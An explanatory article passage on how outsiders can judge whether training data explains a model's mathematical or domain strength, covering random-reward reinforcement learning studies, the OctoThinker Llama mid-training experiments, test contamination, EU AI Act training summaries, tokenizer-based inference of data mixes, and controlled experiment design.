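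Mao and colleagues also found two copies of the model that both initially scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Base models with the same score can therefore differ because of earlier training, in ways that appear only after post-training. A provider's final model may be strong in mathematics partly because of its pretraining or mid-training, even if its base model had ordinary scores.

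The effect also depends on the questions used in training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems in one experiment and on 10,000 general user prompts in another. The gains appeared with the mathematics problems but mostly vanished with the general prompts.

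*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, lists three explanations: the training algorithm amplifies existing habits, the test problems leaked, or bad rewards do less harm to a stronger model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues for the third. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. The explanations are also compatible, since amplification can bring out leaked answers.

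### Giving Llama more mathematics

Unlike these studies, *OctoThinker* changed what a model learned from before reinforcement learning. It trained Llama base models on another 200 billion tokens, of which 72.5% were mathematical web pages and most of the rest was mathematical code, questions and answers, and general web text. It then trained three versions of each model on a further 20 billion tokens. The final mix included long worked solutions for the "long" version, shorter ones for the "short" version, and both for the "hybrid" version.

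| Test (% correct) | Llama 3.2 3B | After 200 billion tokens | After 20 billion more (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30.5 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| MATH-500 | 7.4 | 22.4 | 30.8 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics subjects | 38.6 | 46.3 | 49.7 |

After reinforcement learning, the long version performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B did after the same training. The original Llama had barely improved with that training. It tended to answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the output limit.

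This is much better evidence about data than a comparison of released models. The architecture and number of parameters stayed the same, so neither had kept Llama from reaching this level. A smaller experiment from the same project was better controlled. The researchers trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter Llama on 20 billion tokens each, drawn from different collections of mathematical web pages. Two collections with stricter selection and rewriting led to large gains in reinforcement learning, while a third, FineMath-4plus, led to only marginal gains. All the copies had the same amount of mathematical training, so the difference came from which pages were used and how clean they were.

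The main experiment had no control model trained on 220 billion extra tokens of ordinary text, so some of the improvement could come from longer training, though probably not most of it. The long version's final mix was also 30% worked solutions from collections distilled from DeepSeek's models, so the version that matched Qwen had partly learned from another company's model. This objection applies less to the first 200 billion tokens, because only a small part of them was synthetic, and they produced about two thirds of the hybrid version's gain on MATH-500.

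Some of the later data was also similar to the test problems. The researchers chose question sets partly because they resembled competition problems, and one set builds on the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on problems like those in the tests. Where the comparison with Qwen uses MATH-500, Qwen's score includes problems it had memorised.

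The experiment shows that mathematical text can produce a strength like Qwen's, but not that it produced Qwen's. The explanation is plausible for Qwen2.5-Math, because Alibaba's technical report on that version describes a mathematical corpus of more than a trillion tokens, including text written by earlier Qwen models. However, the report doesn't separate the effects of web pages, synthetic solutions and leaked problems. It is fair to conclude that Qwen's lead in mathematics comes largely from mathematical training data of some kind, and that part of the lead on older tests is memorisation. Nobody outside Alibaba has tested the narrower claim that the company chose a better pretraining mix.

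### What outsiders can learn about a corpus

Outsiders can't describe the training data of most commercial models, let alone change it. Technical reports usually give a token total and a few broad categories. Wu and colleagues note, for example, that the Qwen family was trained on up to 36 trillion tokens, but readers can't tell from that total how much of the text was mathematics.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, from July 2025, asks providers to name the large public datasets they used, the web domains they took the most content from, and any available models they used to generate synthetic data. The last item could reveal some distillation. But the template doesn't ask for mixing ratios, and it lets providers report the amount of text in broad ranges, one of which runs from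 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A reader could learn that a company had collected pages from a medical publisher, but not whether those pages made up 0.01% or 5% of the mix.

Tokenizers provide a more indirect clue. Most are built by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, merges it into a new token and repeats. The published list of merges records which pairs were most common in the sample. In 2024, Hayase and colleagues showed how to infer from this list the mix of languages and code in the sample.

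Suppose, with invented figures, that the pair "th" makes up 3% of adjacent pairs in English and 1% in code, while a double space makes up 0.5% in English and 4% in code. If the tokenizer merged the double space first, it must have been at least as common as "th" in the sample. With r as the share of code:

4r + 0.5(1 − r) ≥ 1r + 3(1 − r)

This gives r ≥ 0.45, so at least 45% of the sample was code. Each further merge adds similar inequalities, which together narrow the range. Hayase and colleagues estimated that about 60% of the text used to train the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude was code, and that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's was not in English.

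These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may have a different mix from the pretraining corpus. Companies also reuse tokenizers. Meta built Llama 3's by extending one from OpenAI, so most of its merges reflect OpenAI's choice of text. The method works best for kinds of text with very different spelling or punctuation. English legal and medical writing share most of their common letter pairs, so the proportion of each would be much harder to estimate.

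A model's ability to complete partial problems can show that particular documents were in its training data, and text generated by a base model can be used to estimate roughly how much of the corpus falls into each broad category. Neither method shows how the training data affected the model's accuracy.

### What an attribution needs

To attribute a strength to training data, researchers have to change the data. In the simplest design, they train two copies of one base model on the same number of tokens, using the medical text in question for one and general text for the other. Both copies then take new tests in medicine and in other subjects. Suppose, with invented scores, that the copy trained on medical text gets 70% in medicine and the other gets 64%, while in other subjects they get 66% and 65%. The medical text improved medicine by 6 points and other subjects by 1, so its specific effect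 on medicine is 5 points. If the provider leads its competitors in medicine by 8 points, the remaining 3 need another explanation.

The control copy rules out longer training as the cause, as it did in Malaquias Junior and colleagues' Brazilian study. Testing other subjects matters because cleaner text might improve accuracy in all of them.

The experiment also has to change the data at the training stage the claim is about. Training a finished base model on additional text tests a claim about mid-training. To test a claim about pretraining, researchers have to train a model from the start without the text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with text on hazardous biology. The models trained with and without the text should then go through the same post-training, since Mao and colleagues' results suggest that some effects of earlier data appear only at that stage.

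Only the provider of a closed model can run this experiment with the real corpus. Companies run such comparisons on small models when they choose their data, and publishing one would be much stronger evidence than claiming to have selected the data carefully. Outsiders can train a competing open model on similar text and see whether the gap closes. If it does, data is a plausible explanation for the provider's lead. If it doesn't, the provider may have had better text, or its lead may come from something else.
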